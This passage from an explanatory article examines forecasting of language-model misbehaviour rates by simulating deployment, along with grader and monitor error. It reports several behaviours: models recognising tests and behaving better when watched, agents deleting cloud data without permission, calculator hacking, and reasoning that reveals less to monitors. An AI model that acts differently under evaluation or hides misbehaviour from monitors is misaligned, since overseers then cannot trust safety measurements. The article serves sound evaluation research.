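Flaws in the simulation caused the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect these flaws arose mainly because their software for generating answers differed from ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed this.

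A developer can measure the second factor, simulation error, before release by replaying the old model's conversations with the old model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for dishonesty and similar misbehavior. OpenAI now compares simulations of the new and old models to cancel such errors.

Scaling a forecast to correct for the previous model's error helps in some categories but not others. For harassment, simulating GPT-5.2 gave 37.6 flags per 100,000, but the real rate was 56.0. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 36.5, and multiplying it by 56.0/37.6 gives 54.4, much closer to the actual rate of 63.4. Across the nine categories of harmful content with published figures, this correction improves four of the GPT-5.4 forecasts and worsens four.

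Changes in conversations will matter more once the simulation improves. In the typical category, the rate varied more within a release than between consecutive releases, although OpenAI's changes to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones would have been better.

### New kinds of misbehavior

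The third hypothesis held. An automated audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehavior. By the rule of three, this would seem to rule out any new kind more common than 0.4 per 100,000 conversations, but the researchers claim to rule out only those more common than 2.9 per 100,000.

They assumed that the audit would find a new kind of misbehavior if it occurred at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and accepted a 5% chance of missing at least one, or 0.5% for each. A count that averages 20 falls below ten 0.5% of the time, so each kind would have to occur at a rate of at least 20 in 700,000, or 2.9 per 100,000, to stay within that limit.

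The claim depends on the audit finding anything that occurs ten times. The evidence for this is one example. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 would have found it before release. But the behavior was fairly common, and the researchers already knew about it. Nothing new appeared with GPT-5.4, so that release could not test whether a simulation reveals new problems in advance.

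OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Measuring rarer failures requires the estimators in the previous section or tests aimed at particular dangers.

### Simulating an agent's tools

A coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and their results depend on files and services that may have changed since the original conversation. An unreleased model with access to the live systems could cause the damage that the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to generate the tools' responses.

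The researchers tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. A judge model was given a real and a simulated continuation of each task and asked which was real. At first it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. They then gave the tool simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. With these additions, the judge picked the simulated continuation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

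A realistic simulation doesn't necessarily give the right incident rate. If an agent deletes data in one task out of 10,000 and the simulation never reproduces this, a judge assessing its realism will hardly notice. Comparing the simulated and real rates directly is a better check. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's coding tasks with GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehavior in the replays were close to the real ones.

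### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders can't repeat the study because it used private conversations. Williams and colleagues tested a substitute, 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. Comparing two models by their WildChat forecasts gave the better model 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

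The public data are much less useful for agents. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found errors about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely related to agents' work than for the others. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations used in the study have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

Outsiders also usually can't see the model's private reasoning, which can help a grader tell a lie from a mistake. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for dishonesty and similar misbehavior only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

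### Why difficult prompts give no rate

OpenAI's older tests use real prompts that had led its models to misbehave. These tests can reveal weaknesses with few prompts. But as the figures for GPT-5.4 show, their failure rates are far higher than the rates in use, and the ratio between the two varies widely.

| Misbehavior | Failures on difficult prompts | Rate in use, per 100,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
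| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 331 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,234 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | – |

Graphic violence looks more than twice as common as sexual content on difficult prompts, but in use it is one-eighth as common. A difficult-prompt test resembles importance sampling without the weights. To recover the rate in use, we would need to know how much more common each kind of prompt is in the test than in real traffic, and nobody knows this for prompts chosen because a model failed on them.

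For their comparison, Williams and colleagues converted the test results into rates by fitting a line for each category to the results of three earlier models. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 passed every prompt in the test, so the conversion gave a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, a sixteenth of the real rate.

Tests on difficult prompts can still rank models if the models tend to fail on similar prompts. Sheahan and Carroll had a grader look for any misbehavior in answers to 10,000 WildChat prompts, then compared the results with scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations designed to provoke serious misbehavior. The two methods put 53 of 55 pairs of models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll caution that ordinary faults, such as invented facts, may largely determine both rankings, in which case the agreement shows little about rare, serious failures.

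A ranking can also be wrong for a single kind of misbehavior. GPT-5.4 failed on 2.9% of the difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing and GPT-5.2 failed on 2.1%, but GPT-5.4's rate in use was about a third lower.

### When the model recognizes the test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in use. Suppose it recognizes a share r of the test tasks and misbehaves with probability f₁ in those and f₀ in the others. Then

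observed rate = r · f₁ + (1 − r) · f₀

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 tasks it doesn't recognize as tests, and never in a test it recognizes. If it recognizes 90% of the tests, the rate observed in testing falls to 1 in 10,000.

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use. It classified as tests at least 98.9% of the conversations in every group of conventional tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Models don't always consider whether they are being tested when they aren't asked. In tests for scheming, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being tested 27% of the time, compared with 0.018% in real use and 0.007% in the simulation.

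Test recognition is a bigger concern for newer agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks. A monitor flagged severe misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without permission, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 runs by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate ratio is 0.47, with a 95% interval from about 0.31 to 0.70. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

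Suspicion of being tested could explain the whole difference of 39 flags only if it was the sole reason Astra behaved well in 39 of about 5,200 tasks, or 0.75%. That is more than five times Sol's overall rate of severe flags. This is possible if Astra is most suspicious in the riskiest tasks. Tool errors are one trigger for such suspicion, according to a reply on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehavior.

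When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model voiced such a suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. That makes the explanation less likely, but the exclusion misses any suspicions that the models left out of their reasoning. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra for deception and sabotage, found voiced suspicions in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning setting. Partly for this reason, it concluded that the low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence about whether Astra is well behaved.

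### When the grader is wrong

All these rates count flags, not confirmed incidents. Let p be the true incident rate, s the grader's *sensitivity* (the share of real incidents it flags) and φ its *false-positive rate* (the share of harmless messages it flags). The observed rate of flags is

q = s · p + φ · (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the corrected rate:

p = (q − φ) / (s − φ)

Suppose 1 in 10,000 messages is an incident, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. In a million messages, the grader flags 90 of the 100 incidents and about 1,000 harmless messages, so about 92% of its flags are false.

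If a new model halves the true rate, the number of flags per million falls by only 4%, from 1,090 to 1,045. The sample-size formula for comparing two versions then gives 8.3 million messages per model, compared with 490,000 with a perfect grader.

The corrected rate is unbiased if the developer knows s and the false-positive rate φ exactly, but a small error in φ can make it very inaccurate. If φ is really 1.1 per 1,000 and the developer uses 1.0, the corrected rate is 2.1 per 10,000, more than twice the true rate. If φ is really 0.9 per 1,000, the corrected rate is negative. Measuring φ with a standard error of 10% would take about 100,000 messages that people had already confirmed to be harmless.

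Errors that differ between models are worse, because more data won't remove them. In the example, if the new model's writing style led to 5% fewer false flags, its incident rate would appear to halve even if the true rate hadn't changed. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the simulation suggested that GPT-5.5 would fabricate more facts than GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations was causing false flags, and that this might affect the two models differently.

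The number of flags can also fall because the monitor misses more incidents. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal misbehavior in its reasoning, which the monitor relies on. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's severe incidents but only 42% of Astra's, the two models could have the same true incident rate and still produce 73 and 34 flags. OpenAI's other tests also suggest that Astra behaves better, so missed incidents are unlikely to explain the whole difference, but we can't rule that out from the flag counts alone.

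The check on GPT-5.4's forecasts has the same problem. It used the same grader before and after release, so a forecast can match the later flag rate even if most flags are false. The graders' false-positive rates must be low, because they flag few answers in total. For extremism, they flagged fewer than 5 per 100,000 of GPT-5.4's answers. But most flags could still be false if real incidents are even rarer than false positives, and OpenAI acknowledges that its labels may be imprecise for rare behavior.

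### Checking flags by hand

The most effective remedy is to have people review every flagged message. In the example, this removes the 1,000 false flags per million and leaves the 90 real incidents the grader caught.

| | Perfect grader | Grader alone | Grader with human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count per million messages, old model | 100 | 1,090 | 90 |
| Count per million messages, new model | 50 | 1,045 | 45 |
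| Observed reduction | 50% | 4% | 50% |
| Messages per model to show the halving | 490,000 | 8.3 million | 545,000 |

People would have to review about 1,160 flags for the two models together, which saves more than 15 million messages. The grader still misses 10% of the incidents, but this hardly affects the comparison if the share is the same for both models.

To estimate how many incidents the grader misses, people also have to review a random sample of unflagged messages, which is much less efficient than reviewing flagged ones. In the example, only about 1 in 100,000 unflagged messages is an incident, so a sample of 3,000 would almost certainly contain none. By the rule of three, the grader could still have missed up to 1,000 incidents per million messages, eleven times as many as it caught. To show that the grader catches at least half of all incidents, people would have to review about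 33,000 unflagged messages and find no incidents.

A developer can reduce this work by sampling more heavily from messages that the grader scored as suspicious but did not flag, then weighting the results. This is importance sampling again, and it has the same weakness of rarely finding incidents that the grader scored as entirely harmless.

Another option is to test the grader on known incidents. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking a grader's labels against human ones on cases not used to develop its instructions, and reporting its precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (another name for sensitivity). For very rare events, such as an agent deleting a database, it advises concentrating on missed incidents, because people can easily check the few flags.

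Precision depends on how common incidents are in the test set. If half the test cases were incidents, the grader in the example would have a precision of 99.9%, but in use its precision is 8%. Sensitivity on the test set is a better guide to sensitivity in use, provided the known incidents resemble those in use.

The GPT-5.5 system card gives such figures for OpenAI's monitor of internal coding agents. On 21 transcripts that people had labeled severe, the monitor recognized the severity in 97.6% of attempts. With so few transcripts, even a perfect result would show only that its sensitivity was above about 87%. If people found these transcripts through the monitor's own flags, the 97.6% is also too high, because the set would leave out incidents the monitor missed. On 63 borderline cases, its sensitivity was 69%.

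OpenAI also removed a category of misbehavior from the monitor's instructions to test how well it would recognize a kind that nobody had anticipated. The monitor then rated fewer than half of the severe incidents as severe, although it gave 95% of them at least the next lower rating. At the time, people mainly reviewed flags rated severe, so they might have missed more than half of the severe incidents of an unfamiliar kind. OpenAI was developing further stages to send reviewers unusual cases with lower ratings.

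### Comparing published rates

Rates from successive system cards are hard to compare because OpenAI keeps changing how it measures them. For harassment, GPT-5.4 had 63 flags per 100,000 answers in use, and the forecasts were 56 for GPT-5.5 and 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the drop probably comes from changes in the measurement, because OpenAI found no significant difference in harassment when it simulated GPT-5.5 and Sol with the same method.

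The rates for internal coding agents are also hard to compare. OpenAI put severe misbehavior at 0.01% of tasks for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and at 0.135% for Sol in September, but between the two reports it changed its severity ratings and increased the number of categories from 6 to 11. Sol did have more severe flags than GPT-5.5 when OpenAI tested both in the same way, but the published rates can't show how many more.

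OpenAI also could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with that model's real rates, because it had changed the simulation. It says it will make this comparison a priority for future releases. A developer that changes its grader can avoid the problem by running the old and new versions side by side for one release. It can then use the old grader's results to check the last forecast and the new grader's results as the starting point for the next.
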